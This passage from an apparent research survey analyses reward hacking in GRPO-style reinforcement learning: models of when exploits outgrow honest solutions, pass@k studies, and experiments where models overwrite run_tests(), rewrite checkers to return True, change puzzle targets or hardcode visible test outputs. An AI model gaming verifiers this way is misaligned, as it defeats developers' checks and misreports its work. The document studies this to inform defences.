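| 0.2 | 6.6 | 8.6 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 12.4 | 13.8 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 68.0 | 69.1 | 0.95 | 0.45 |

The exploit becomes as common as honest attempts in one-eighth of the time when honest attempts pass 20 percent of the time rather than 90 percent. By then the true reward has fallen to half its original value in every row, while the proxy reward has risen.

Starting out rare delays an exploit only slightly in this model. An exploit that starts ten times rarer needs only 2.3/(1 − s) more units of time, which is 2.9 units when s is 0.2. The model assumes that training responds smoothly to very small probabilities, but in a real run, an exploit that never appears in a group receives no reinforcement.

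Liu argues that GRPO stays close to an exponential tilt, and measured a total variation distance of less than 0.0003 over the range tested. However, Liu starts from natural-gradient updates and examines how much GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes them. The analysis does not include the extra factor of pᵢ from Rad and colleagues' ordinary gradients.

With that factor, the exploit still overtakes the honest strategy, because it passes more often. But the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities grows at a rate of 2w(1 − w)(1 − s), where w is the exploit's current probability, instead of 1 − s. The exploit therefore gains very slowly at first. Without the division by the standard deviation, it becomes as probable as the honest strategy at a time of about 506/(1 − s), and if it starts ten times rarer, this takes about ten times longer. How much rarity delays an exploit therefore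 depends on the type of update. Language models fit neither version exactly, since they do not have a separate logit for each strategy.

### When honest attempts improve

Liu's success rates are fixed, but the purpose of training is to make honest attempts more successful. If s changes over time, the exponent (1 − s)t becomes the accumulated gap between the two pass rates:

∫₀ᵗ (1 − s(u)) du

The exploit still needs a total of about 6.9 to draw level. Whether it gets there depends on how quickly honest failures disappear.

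Suppose honest attempts initially fail 80 percent of the time. If the failure rate halves every 3 units of time, the exploit levels off at 3 percent of attempts. If it halves every 5 units, the exploit levels off at 24 percent. If it halves every 8 units, the exploit reaches half of all attempts after about 16 units and levels off at 91 percent. The exploit ends up in the majority when the halving time is longer than about 6 units.

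Improvement in honest attempts can stop the exploit's share from growing, but that share shrinks only if honest attempts pass more often than the exploit does. If the honest pass rate s stops improving at any value below 1, the exploit's advantage keeps accumulating and the exploit eventually becomes the dominant behaviour.

How much the exploit grows also depends on how honest attempts improve. For example, 20 percent of honest attempts might initially use a method that always passes, while the rest use one that always fails. Training can then raise s just by moving probability from the failing method to the passing one. The accumulated gap reaches only ln 5, or about 1.6, and the exploit rises from 0.1 percent of attempts to 0.5 percent. This agrees with Mroueh's result, because 0.5 percent was the exploit's share of accepted responses at the start.

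Mroueh's model and the race with fixed s differ on whether the policy can learn which honest attempts will pass. If it can, it will drop the failing ones and honest work will become as reliable as the exploit. If the failures are unpredictable, or avoiding them requires a skill the policy does not have, honest work remains at a disadvantage.

A spreading exploit can also slow honest improvement. In a group of eight, the lone genuine solution's advantage of 2.65 falls to 0.77 if four of the other rollouts pass by using an exploit, and to zero if all seven do. The exploit also leaves fewer honest attempts to learn from. The calculations with a predetermined s omit this slowdown, so they may overestimate how long honest work keeps improving.

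### Hack bias and leakage

Moya and colleagues start from the gradients of a general policy, without assuming that each behaviour has its own logit, and ask when the hacked share, q, will grow. Let v_G be the gradient of the log-probability of all genuine solutions taken together, and let v_H and v_N be the corresponding gradients for accepted errors and rejected responses.

The gradient of the expected proxy reward is gv_G + hv_H, so each kind of accepted response influences the update in proportion to its probability. The hacked share grows if moving in this direction raises the log-probability of accepted errors faster than that of genuine solutions. Proposition 3.2 rewrites this condition as

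(v_H − v_G) · (v_G − v_N) + q|v_H − v_G|² > 0

The dot between the brackets is a dot product, which is positive when two directions partly agree and negative when they partly oppose each other.

Moya and colleagues call the second term hack bias. The verifier rewards the errors it accepts, so these errors pull the update towards themselves. The pull is never negative and is proportional to their share of accepted responses. If the gradients stay the same, a larger share produces a stronger pull, which can increase the share further.

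The first term is correctness-to-hack leakage. It measures whether the changes that favour genuine solutions over rejected responses also favour accepted errors over genuine solutions. In the train puzzle, for example, a policy might fail because it misreads the directions in the prompt. Learning to copy them accurately could help it find the rule but would help it even more to list each train's direction, so the leakage would be positive. If the policy instead learned to look for a property that the eastbound trains share, this would favour the rule and the leakage would be negative. Negative leakage can outweigh hack bias and make the hacked share fall.

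The simplest case has one genuine solution, one exploit and one failing response, each with its own logit. Leakage is then −1 and hack bias is 2q, so the hacked share grows only if it already exceeds one half. This matches Rad and colleagues' finding that the more common of two equally rewarded modes displaces the other.

The threshold can be much lower when responses share parameters. Moya and colleagues trained a log-linear policy, which scores responses using a fixed set of features, starting with a hacked share of 30 percent. Both the hacked share and acceptance rose during training.

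Shared parameters can be especially helpful to an exploit that works on many prompts. Suppose there are N equally common prompts whose genuine solutions require unrelated changes to the parameters, while the same change makes the exploit more likely on all of them. Assume also that the individual gradients are equally long and that the exploit's gradient is perpendicular to those of the genuine solutions. Averaging over prompts leaves the exploit's gradient at full length, but divides the squared length of the genuine solutions' gradient by N. Moya and colleagues' condition then simplifies to

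h|v_H|² > g|v_G|²

If genuine solutions start ten times as common as the exploit, the exploit gains share once N exceeds 10. An exploit that is in the minority on every prompt can therefore still grow faster than the genuine solutions. However, real skills transfer between prompts, so the number of unrelated solutions may be far smaller than the number of prompts.

### When a growing share reduces correctness

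A rising hacked share does not necessarily mean that the policy is getting worse at the task. The probability of a genuine solution is g = p(1 − q), which changes at the rate

dg/dt = (1 − q) · dp/dt − p · dq/dt

The first term is the gain from passing more often, and the second is the loss from more errors among the passes. Suppose p rises from 0.40 to 0.50 and the hacked share starts at 25 percent. If the share rises to 30 percent, g increases from 0.30 to 0.35. If it rises to 40 percent, g stays at 0.30, and if it rises to 45 percent, g falls to 0.275.

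By Proposition 3.1, training on the verifier's reward produces a later policy with a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than an earlier one if and only if the loss exceeds the gain at some moment. The proof uses gradient flow, under which the proxy reward never falls. If the true reward g is falling, the gradient cannot be zero, so the proxy reward must be rising. Conversely, if g is lower at a later time, it must have been falling at some point in between.

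The outcome can depend on the initial mixture. When Moya and colleagues started the log-linear policy with a hacked share of 10 percent, acceptance and correctness both improved throughout the recorded period. With a starting share of 30 percent, correctness rose and then fell, and with 50 percent it fell from the beginning.

These runs also show a limitation of the propositions. Both growth conditions describe the policy at a single moment, but the gradients change as it learns. Early in the second run, a developer could have seen that correctness was rising but could not have concluded that it would keep rising. Moya and colleagues also assume exact gradients, a fixed verifier and a fixed set of prompts.

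### Conditions that favour an exploit

An exploit is most likely to take over when it passes reliably, it works on many prompts, and honest attempts rarely succeed. Liu's model combines these conditions in a single comparison, because a strategy's growth depends on its pass rate averaged over all prompts.

An exploit that always passes on 60 percent of tasks and always fails on the rest has an average pass rate of 0.6. It catches up with honest attempts that pass 20 percent of the time after about 17 units, twice as long as an exploit that works on every task would take, but it dies out against honest attempts that pass 90 percent of the time. A wrong program that passes on only one task in a thousand, because the tests for that task miss an edge case, has an average pass rate of 0.001, so as a general strategy it loses to almost any honest attempts. It can still become common on that one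 task if the policy learns to treat the task differently.

Policies can also learn to use an exploit selectively. Suppose half the prompts are easy, with an honest pass rate of 95 percent, and half are hard, with an honest pass rate of 5 percent. If a policy uses the same mixture of strategies on both, its average honest pass rate is 50 percent, and an exploit that always passes becomes as likely as honest solving after 13.8 units. If the policy can distinguish the prompts and adjust its mixture for each kind, this takes about 7 units on the hard prompts and 138 on the easy ones. A low rate of cheating on easy tasks would then give little information about cheating on hard ones, where developers most need training to turn rare successes into reliable skills.

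## What pass@k measurements show about rare correct reasoning

A policy that solves a problem in 1 percent of its attempts has about a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, because 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.92. If training raises the success rate to 90 percent, pass@1 rises by 89 percentage points but pass@256 rises by only about 8. The policy could already find the solution occasionally, and training made it do so reliably, which is the main benefit of giving rare passes a large weight.

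Training can also make a rare solution rarer. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, notes that a success rate of 0.01 percent gives a pass@256 of only 2.5 percent. A fall from 1 percent to 0.01 percent would barely affect pass@1 but would remove almost all of the policy's ability to solve the problem by repeated sampling.

### Base models catch up at large k

Yue and colleagues compared base models with the same models after RLVR. For mathematics they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B. The trained versions came from the SimpleRL-Zoo project, which had applied GRPO to GSM8K and MATH problems, rewarding only correct answers. The six test sets ranged from grade-school problems to AIME 2024.

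The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a benchmark that includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percent ahead at k = 128. Two other trained models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, began with leads of nearly 30 percent on AIME 2024 but fell behind as k increased. Yue and colleagues reported the same pattern for code and visual reasoning.

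Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR mostly makes existing reasoning more likely, because the base models already gave substantial probability to the kind of reasoning that the trained models produced. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, did add new reasoning patterns. They also compared six training algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, by measuring how far the trained model's pass@1 fell short of the base model's pass@256. The gap was large for all six, so the trained models still could not reliably solve many problems that the base model could solve occasionally.

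Sharpening alone need not make the trained model fall behind at large k. Such a loss would mean training had also eliminated some rare solutions. That claim needs stronger evidence because the differences are small.

### Which crossovers are real

Two models' pass@k curves can cross by chance. Estimates of pass@k at neighbouring values of k reuse the same samples, so an error at k = 100 will probably recur at k = 101. Yang therefore calculated confidence bands that cover the whole curve at once, and counted a crossover only if the trained model was significantly ahead at some k and significantly behind at a larger one.

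Yang tested nine public models on 1,000 mathematics problems, with response limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens. All four SimpleRL-Zoo models from Yue and colleagues' study fell behind their base models, at values of k between 25 and 74. Only the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model met Yang's standard, narrowly, and none met it after a correction for testing several models.

Failing this test does not rule out a crossover. Yang estimated that 1,000 problems with 256 samples each would detect a loss as small as the one measured for ProRL-1.5B, another of the nine, only 21 percent of the time. Raising this to 80 percent would take about 8,000 problems. Adding problems helps much more than adding samples per problem, because the loss comes from a small fraction of problems.

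Token limits also distort the comparison. A response that runs out of tokens before giving an answer counts as wrong, and base models often write longer or less focused responses. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, 30.6 percent of the base model's responses ran out, compared with 12.2 percent for DeepScaleR-1.5B, the model trained from it. DeepScaleR led by 19.1 points at k = 1, and the curves did not cross. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, 5.6 percent of the base model's responses and 0.4 percent of DeepScaleR's ran out. DeepScaleR's lead at k = 1 shrank to 7.6 points, and the curves showed a statistically significant crossover.

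In this case, the tight token limit hid a crossover. A tight limit can also make trained models appear worse than their base model. On code problems with a limit of 2,000 tokens, the trained models hit the limit more often than their base model and scored lower at every k up to 64. But truncation explains little about the three Qwen-based SimpleRL-Zoo models, since fewer than 2 percent of responses from either the trained or the base models hit the limit.

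For a cleaner test, Yang assembled 1,060 competition problems, removed any that overlapped with DeepScaleR's training data, and allowed 32,000 tokens.

| Trained model | Base pass@1 | Trained pass@1 | Trained minus base at k = 128 | Significant crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 60% | 68% | −2.0 points | Yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | 60% | 72% | −2.1 points | Yes |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 74% | 80% | +0.8 points | No |
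| Skywork-OR1-7B | 74% | 78% | −0.1 points | No |

Truncation cannot easily explain the two significant crossovers, because it mainly hurt the base model. DeepScaleR's crossover would remain significant even if 83 percent of the base model's truncated failures were counted as successes. For these models, training made many solutions more reliable and lost a few, and the gains at k = 1 are several times larger than the losses at k = 128.

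### How training loses rare solutions

At k = 128, the loss comes from problems that the base model solved at least once in 128 attempts and the trained model never solved. DeepScaleR and ProRL each had 33 such problems, or 3.1 percent of the set. Based on Yang's figures, DeepScaleR solved about 12 problems that its base model never solved, and ProRL about 11.

Problems of similar initial difficulty had very different outcomes. The base model solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all.

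The closest match to the 1 percent example is a group of 27 problems the base model solved exactly once. DeepScaleR failed all 128 attempts on 59 percent of these, and ProRL on 44 percent. Chance explains part of this, because a solution with an unchanged probability of 1 in 128 would be missed in all 128 attempts 37 percent of the time. Among the problems the trained models did solve, the median success rate was seven times the base model's. Rare correct reasoning often, but not always, became much more common, as the case for group-relative training predicts.

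Failures on the lost problems were mostly consistent. More than 99 percent of responses finished normally and gave an answer, and a single wrong answer accounted for 51 to 58 percent of responses for the two models in the clean test. On one probability problem, the trained model answered 89/125 in 125 of 128 attempts; the correct answer was 179/250. Its reasoning sometimes included the step needed for the right answer but then dropped it. Yang found no correct answers that the checker had wrongly rejected. The repeated wrong answers became dominant even though the verifier would have given them no reward, so they were not exploits.

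In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) offers an explanation based on how seldom training groups contain a rare solution. A group with no passing answer produces no update of its own, but updates from other prompts still change the shared parameters and can make the rare solution even less likely before training can reinforce it.

Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. Averaged over three runs, pass@1 rose from 10.2 to 25.1 percent while pass@256 fell from 69.1 to 68.3 percent. Zhou found large losses on what the paper calls boundary prompts, where the base model's success rate was below 10 percent but its pass@256 was above 40 percent. On a diagnostic set of 3,000 prompts, the trained model no longer solved an average of 654 boundary prompts that the base model had solved. The size of this effect is uncertain because another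 table in the paper lists only 201 lost prompts across all levels of difficulty.

As a remedy, Zhou sampled eight responses from the base model for each training prompt. If none passed, Zhou replaced the usual GRPO update for that prompt with a penalty for moving away from the base model. This raised pass@1 to 29.0 percent and pass@256 to 73.0 percent, and reduced the number of lost boundary prompts to 91. The result covers one model family and two mathematics benchmarks.

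This protection depends on which rollouts pass the verifier, so it would preserve a rare exploit as readily as a rare solution. Without it, an exploit that works on many prompts is less likely to disappear than a solution that works on only one. Zhou's updates used 2,048 rollouts, eight for each of 256 prompts. An exploit that the policy uses 1 percent of the time on every prompt would appear about 20 times in each update. A solution that the policy finds 1 percent of the time on a single prompt would appear in about 8 percent of that prompt's groups.

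Yang also compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate reference solutions. Four versions of GRPO trained from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B fell behind that base model at values of k between 178 and 234. At k = 4,096, they solved 10 to 17 fewer problems out of 3,000 than the base model, while the fine-tuned model solved 24 more. One version of GRPO had gained 23 points at k = 1, about twice as much as fine-tuning. GRPO also reduced the average number of different answers per problem from 18.2 to about 4, while fine-tuning reduced it to 8.6.

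### Gains from random rewards

Pass@1 can rise sharply even when the reward does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded.

Random rewards don't depend on what a response contains, so without clipping their average effect on the policy would be zero. Shao and colleagues traced the gain to clipping, which they found can amplify behaviour the model already favours. In this model, one such behaviour was writing code as part of its reasoning without running it, and the share of responses that did this rose from 65 percent to over 90 percent. Similar rewards often produced no gain in Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models.

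Memorization is a competing explanation. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which models saw the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6 percent of problems, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. The gains from random rewards also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, and only correct rewards gave stable gains on an uncontaminated benchmark. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) adds that a mismatched prompt format probably made the base model's accuracy look too low, which would exaggerate any improvement.

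Neither explanation is complete. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found that clipping under random rewards makes a model's outputs less varied, but this alone is not enough to improve accuracy. It also argues that gains can occur without contamination. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), an OLMo 2 model was trained with random rewards on strings of random tokens, and the results differed sharply depending on whether the prompt also told it to solve a mathematics problem. This suggests that the prompt can bring out abilities that the updates then make easier to use. Gupta and Joshi consider the cause unresolved because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings.

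The size of the effect matters more for judging a verifier than the disagreement about its cause. On this model and benchmark, a reward with no information about correctness produced almost three-quarters of the gain from a correct one. A developer who saw only the 21-point improvement could wrongly conclude that the verifier was working well. Training the same model with random rewards is a useful comparison, and testing on problems published after the model's training data was collected reduces the risk of giving credit for memorized answers.

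### A rare skill and a rare exploit have the same curve

Pass@k has a more basic limitation, because a verifier decides what counts as a pass. If one policy passes 1 percent of the time with a genuine solution, another passes 1 percent of the time with an exploit, and training raises both rates to 90 percent, then pass@k is the same for both policies before and after training.

| | Genuine solution | Exploit |
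|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 before training | 1% | 1% |
| Pass@256 before training | 92% | 92% |
| Pass@1 after training | 90% | 90% |
| Pass@256 before training, counting only correct work | 92% | 0% |
| Pass@1 after training, counting only correct work | 90% | 0% |

The first three rows would look like successful sharpening in both cases. Only a stricter judgement, shown in the last two rows, separates them.

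Large values of k make this problem worse, because a question counts as solved if the grader accepts even one flawed solution among hundreds of attempts. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a policy that picked one at random would have a pass@1 of 0.1 percent and a pass@1024 of 64 percent. Real models do not guess uniformly, but lucky answers could still account for part of a base model's high pass@k at large k.

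Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5 percent of the time. On GSM8K, they found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of the base model's 25 such problems and for 23 of the trained model's 25. On AIME 2024, they found a valid chain for five of the base model's six such problems, after excluding an ambiguous case, and for four of the trained model's six.

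This is good evidence that the base models could sometimes reason correctly about hard problems, but it does not measure the hacked share. The check would count a problem with one valid solution and ten lucky answers as a success, even though ten of the eleven passes would be accepted errors if the task required valid reasoning.

### Counting only answers with correct reasoning

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter measure called CoT-Pass@K. It keeps the usual pass@k formula but counts each sample as a success only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer.

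One example shows how much the two counts can differ. An AIME 2024 problem colours each corner of an octagon red or blue at random. It asks for the probability that some rotation moves every blue corner to a position that was originally red. Wen and colleagues give a solution by the base model Qwen2.5-32B that counts the suitable colourings as follows:

| Blue corners | Base model's count | Correct count |
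|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 20 | 28 |
| 3 | 40 | 56 |
| 4 | 46 | 22 |
| Total | 115 | 115 |

The model wrongly excluded colourings with two or three blue corners and included too many with four. The errors cancelled, so the model gave the correct probability of 115/256. An answer checker would pass this response, but CoT-Pass@K would not count it.

Wen and colleagues compared the base model with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which was trained from that model on about 17,000 mathematics problems. The base model again caught up on ordinary pass@k as k grew, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data ended.

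The advantage was less clear on MATH-500 and AMC23, where the base model could already solve most problems correctly with enough attempts, and absent on Minerva. For a 7-billion-parameter model already distilled from a stronger one, RLVR brought no clear gain in mathematics at large k, even when measured by CoT-Pass@K. It did improve ordinary pass@k in competitive programming, where Wen and colleagues, like Yue and colleagues, judged solutions by tests alone.

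They also measured how reasoning changed during a repeat of the DAPO training. Among correct answers, the average share with correct reasoning rose throughout, on both easy and hard problems. If valid reasoning is part of the task, this means the share of hacked answers fell. Outcome-only training can therefore favour genuine solutions even though they receive the same reward as lucky answers.

Wen and colleagues explain this with a theorem whose main assumption is that correct reasoning leads to a correct answer more often than incorrect reasoning does. If the respective probabilities are α and β, the expected advantage of correct reasoning is proportional to α − β and therefore positive. The assumption is plausible for lucky guesses, which usually fail. But β is an average, so it can be low even when one exploit reliably succeeds, and the same is true of the false-positive rate in Rad and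 colleagues' model. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training can reinforce flawed reasoning when the assumption fails.

The improvement also did not eliminate flawed reasoning that reached correct answers. After 400 steps, the policy answered most training problems correctly almost every time, but on the median problem only about 70 percent of its correct answers had correct reasoning. Groups with only correct answers produce no update, so the outcome reward cannot remove the remaining flaws.

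### How reliable the judge is

Wen and colleagues used another language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, to judge the reasoning, so these findings depend on its accuracy. They did not report its error rate, but acknowledged that it was "not infallible" and sometimes gave conflicting verdicts on the same response. They therefore ran it three times on each response and reported results under three rules, which counted the reasoning as correct if at least one, at least two or all three runs accepted it.

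If the judge wrongly accepts flawed reasoning with probability p, three independent runs will all do so with probability p³. However, runs of the same model on the same text can make the same mistake, so they may not be independent. Suppose a policy reaches the right answer by flawed reasoning 2 percent of the time and never by correct reasoning. If the judge wrongly accepts 5 percent of these responses, CoT-Pass@1024 will be about 64 percent when it should be zero. Requiring three independent acceptances would cut this to 0.3 percent, but if the three verdicts always agreed, it would stay at 64 percent.

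The base model produced more flawed solutions, so false acceptances would probably help it more and are unlikely to explain the trained model's lead. False rejections are a greater concern. The judge's instructions listed missing steps and incomplete justification as errors, and a base model might give a valid solution without writing out every step. Wen and colleagues manually inspected cases in which a model had a small positive pass@k but a CoT-Pass@K of zero, where such mistakes would matter most. They agreed with the judge's rejections but did not publish enough information to estimate its overall error rate.

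The judge's verdicts also did not affect the reward, so training did not reward the policy for fooling the judge. Using the verdicts as a training signal would remove that protection.

Another experiment by Wen and colleagues provides some evidence that does not depend on the judge. They fine-tuned the original base model on reasoning collected at different stages of training, then tested it on AIME 2024 and 2025. Fine-tuning on reasoning from later stages produced higher pass@1, and fine-tuning on the final model's reasoning matched that model's pass@1. Quality improved over training even among responses the judge had marked incorrect, so some of them probably contained useful reasoning alongside their errors.

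## Experiments in which a rare exploit takes over

Several groups have tested whether an exploit spreads by training open models in environments with a deliberate loophole. They measured the true reward with a stricter check that was left out of the training reward. In some runs an exploit grew from less than 1 percent of responses to most of them within 200 steps, while in others it hardly spread.

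### Overwriting the test function

A 2025 experiment gave Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, 992 medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website for programming practice. For each problem, a function called run_tests() contained all the tests, and the model's code could redefine it, as in the earlier example of a group of eight. The prompt mentioned run_tests() briefly but did not explain the loophole.

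The researchers counted a response as a hack if it passed its own version of run_tests() but failed the original tests.

Before training, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in only 0.09 percent of responses. Under GRPO, it began hacking regularly after about 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, in runs without monitors, 79 percent of responses to unseen problems were hacks. Another 14 percent overwrote the function but solved the problem anyway. A control model trained without the loophole almost never hacked.

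Each batch contained 256 rollouts, 16 for each of 16 prompts. At the starting rate, the chance that a batch contains at least one attempted hack is

1 − (1 − 0.0009)²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.21

so about four batches in five would contain none. But 80 steps use more than 20,000 rollouts, and about 18 of these would contain an attempt even if training had not yet made attempts more common. The calculation assumes that every prompt is equally likely to produce one. If a few prompts account for most attempts, even fewer batches would contain any.

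The starting rate is also uncertain. The researchers sampled ten responses to each of the 113 test problems, so a single attempt among the 1,130 responses would give a rate of 0.09 percent. If the figure comes from one attempt, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.002 to 0.5 percent. The share of batches with an attempt could then be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 70 percent.

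The first hacks would usually have been in groups that also contained correct solutions, because the untrained model solved about 20 percent of its attempts at the training problems. In a group of 16 with one hack and three correct solutions, each of the four would have an advantage of 1.7, compared with 3.9 for an attempt that was the only one to pass. The researchers had removed problems that the model always solved, partly because hacking emerged within a reasonable number of steps only if the problems were hard enough.

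Responses that solved the problem and also overwrote the test function probably helped the exploit to spread. Rewarding one of these responses makes both the correct algorithm and the overwriting more likely. Once a response overwrites the tests, it passes whether or not the algorithm works, so the reward no longer favours a correct algorithm. In some runs, these mixed responses later declined while pure hacks increased, which means the model was becoming less likely to solve the problem.

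Qwen3-4B is unlikely to have misread the mention of run_tests() as a request to write that function, because the same wording very rarely produced the behaviour before training. The researchers also tried a prompt that described the function in more detail and one that made clear that defining it would override the evaluation. The model still learned to hack with both, although the rate reached only about 21 percent with the more detailed description. The researchers ran each variation only once.

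### Where the first exploits come from

Qwen3-4B could already produce the exploit before training, though rarely. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied how a model might acquire that starting ability. It gives the model a number puzzle in two files. The first lists some numbers and a target, and the model must write in it an arithmetic expression that uses each number once and equals the target. The second contains the code that checks the answer. The model returns both files, so it can also change the puzzle or the check. The proxy reward depends on whether the returned check passes, and the true reward depends on whether the expression solves the original puzzle.

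In one puzzle, the goal is to make 57 from the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10. A correct answer is 83 − 96/6 − 10, but two of the trained models missed it. One tried three expressions, the last of which equals 175, and then changed the target to 175. The other rewrote the check to return True for any answer, including the blank one it submitted.

Khalifa and colleagues first applied GRPO directly to eight Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack. The other six got better at the puzzles, even though using the same loophole would have earned them the same reward. This result does not show whether those six never sampled an exploit or sampled one too rarely for it to spread.

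Khalifa and colleagues next fine-tuned a model on a stronger model's solutions, as developers often do before reinforcement learning. They collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the check. In roughly 190 of these, or about 1.2 percent, o4-mini had tampered with the files when it could not find an answer.

Hacking was still close to zero after fine-tuning, but during GRPO it peaked at 80 to 90 percent in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Neither model had learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone. In a final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked 85 percent of the time with ordinary sampling and 96 percent when it always chose its most probable next token. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20 percent, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero.

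A control run links the takeover to those 190 or so examples. When Khalifa and colleagues removed them before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and then repeated the same GRPO training, hacking stayed near zero and the true reward reached about 0.78.

They also used smaller fine-tuning sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5, 10 or 20 percent were hacks. The table gives the approximate hacking rates that three small models reached after GRPO.

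| Model | 5% hacks | 10% or 20% hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45–52% |

A higher proportion of hacks made hacking start sooner in all three models but did not change Llama's final hacking rate. Khalifa and colleagues attribute the differences to the proportion of hacks alone. But because the total number of examples was fixed, a higher proportion also meant more hacks and fewer honest examples, so the test cannot fully separate these causes.

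A comparison with the larger data set suggests that the number of hacks is not the main factor. The 5 percent version contained 100 hacks, about half as many as the larger set, yet Llama-3.2-3B went on to hack about 80 percent of the time, versus less than 20 percent with the larger set. The small set also contained 1,900 honest solutions, compared with about 15,400. A model that has seen fewer honest solutions will probably fail more often when it tries to solve a puzzle honestly, which gives an exploit a larger advantage.

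Oddly, Qwen2.5-3B hacked about 60 percent of the time after reinforcement learning alone, but only about 19 percent of the time when it was first fine-tuned on the 5 percent set. The honest examples in the other 95 percent of that set may also explain this result, if they improved the model's honest solving enough to outweigh the effect of the hacks.

Fine-tuning affected which exploit a model used as well as how often. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which was trained with reinforcement learning alone, changed the target in all of its hacks. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had been fine-tuned on o4-mini's hacks, almost always disabled the check. Disabling the check is more reliable because it requires no arithmetic, whereas changing the target works only if the model correctly calculates the value of its own expression.

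### What happens to honest solving

As hacking spread in Countdown-Code, honest solving stopped improving or got worse. In the two models that learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone, the true reward levelled off at about the time hacking began. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the true reward fell while the proxy reward kept rising.

The hacks may have caused the plateaus by replacing honest attempts from which the model could have learned. Alternatively, honest progress may have stalled first, leaving the exploit as the only way to earn more reward. The timing alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations, and both could be true.

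Khalifa and colleagues also tried giving hacks a smaller reward of 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, while genuine solutions still earned 1. This kept the hacking rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct below 20 percent, and the model's true reward recovered and kept rising. The penalty requires information that the verifier does not provide, but that information is easy to get in this environment because every hack changes the files, which can be detected by simply comparing them with the originals.

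Under group-relative scoring, the effect of such a penalty depends on the other rollouts in the group. Suppose a hack earns 0.25 and the other seven rollouts earn 0. The hack's advantage is still +2.65, the same as without the penalty, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the reduction. If four of the others are instead genuine solutions and three are failures, the hack's advantage is −0.59, compared with +0.77 without the penalty. A partial penalty therefore works only on problems for which the policy already finds some genuine solutions.

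Telling the model not to tamper with the tests also reduced hacking, but it hurt performance more. With a mild instruction, the true reward settled at about 0.4, and with a stricter one it fell to zero.

Models that learned to hack the number puzzles also cheated more on other tasks. Khalifa and colleagues tested them on HumanEval, showing them up to three tests per problem and hiding the rest. Another language model, GPT-5-nano, judged which solutions that passed the visible tests were hacks. The hack rate rose from 3 percent in the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 38 percent by the end of training, and from 4 to 41 percent in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. For Qwen3-8B, it was 3 percent after fine-tuning and 17 percent after GRPO.

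The models had practised disabling the check, but in these hacks they copied expected outputs from the visible tests into the program or returned a constant that happened to pass. One problem asks for the largest number that divides n and is smaller than n. Both of its visible tests had the answer 1, and a trained model wrote a function that always returned 1. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general tendency to exploit the reward. The exact rates are less certain because the judge disagreed with human labels on 4 to 25 percent of the HumanEval solutions compared, depending on the model.

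### When honest reward is scarce

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, tested more directly how honest success affects the spread of an exploit. They used LeetCode problems and let the policy overwrite run_tests(), as in the Qwen3-4B experiment. Their main models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, came out before RLVR was a standard part of training, so earlier reinforcement learning is unlikely to have taught them to hack.

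Both models went through the same three phases in each of five runs with different random seeds:

1. In roughly the first 10 steps, many rollouts overwrote the test function but failed anyway. The new function usually contained assertions, which stop a program with an error if a condition is false, and the model's own solution did not satisfy them.
2. From about step 10 to step 25, overwriting became less common. The models mostly tried to solve the problems but seldom succeeded.
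3. After about step 25, overwriting returned and came to dominate. The new functions only printed messages, so they could not fail.

Attempts to overwrite the tests were therefore common from the start, but successful ones were rare. Some of the early attempts may not have been meant to cheat, since programmers often write assertions to test their own code.

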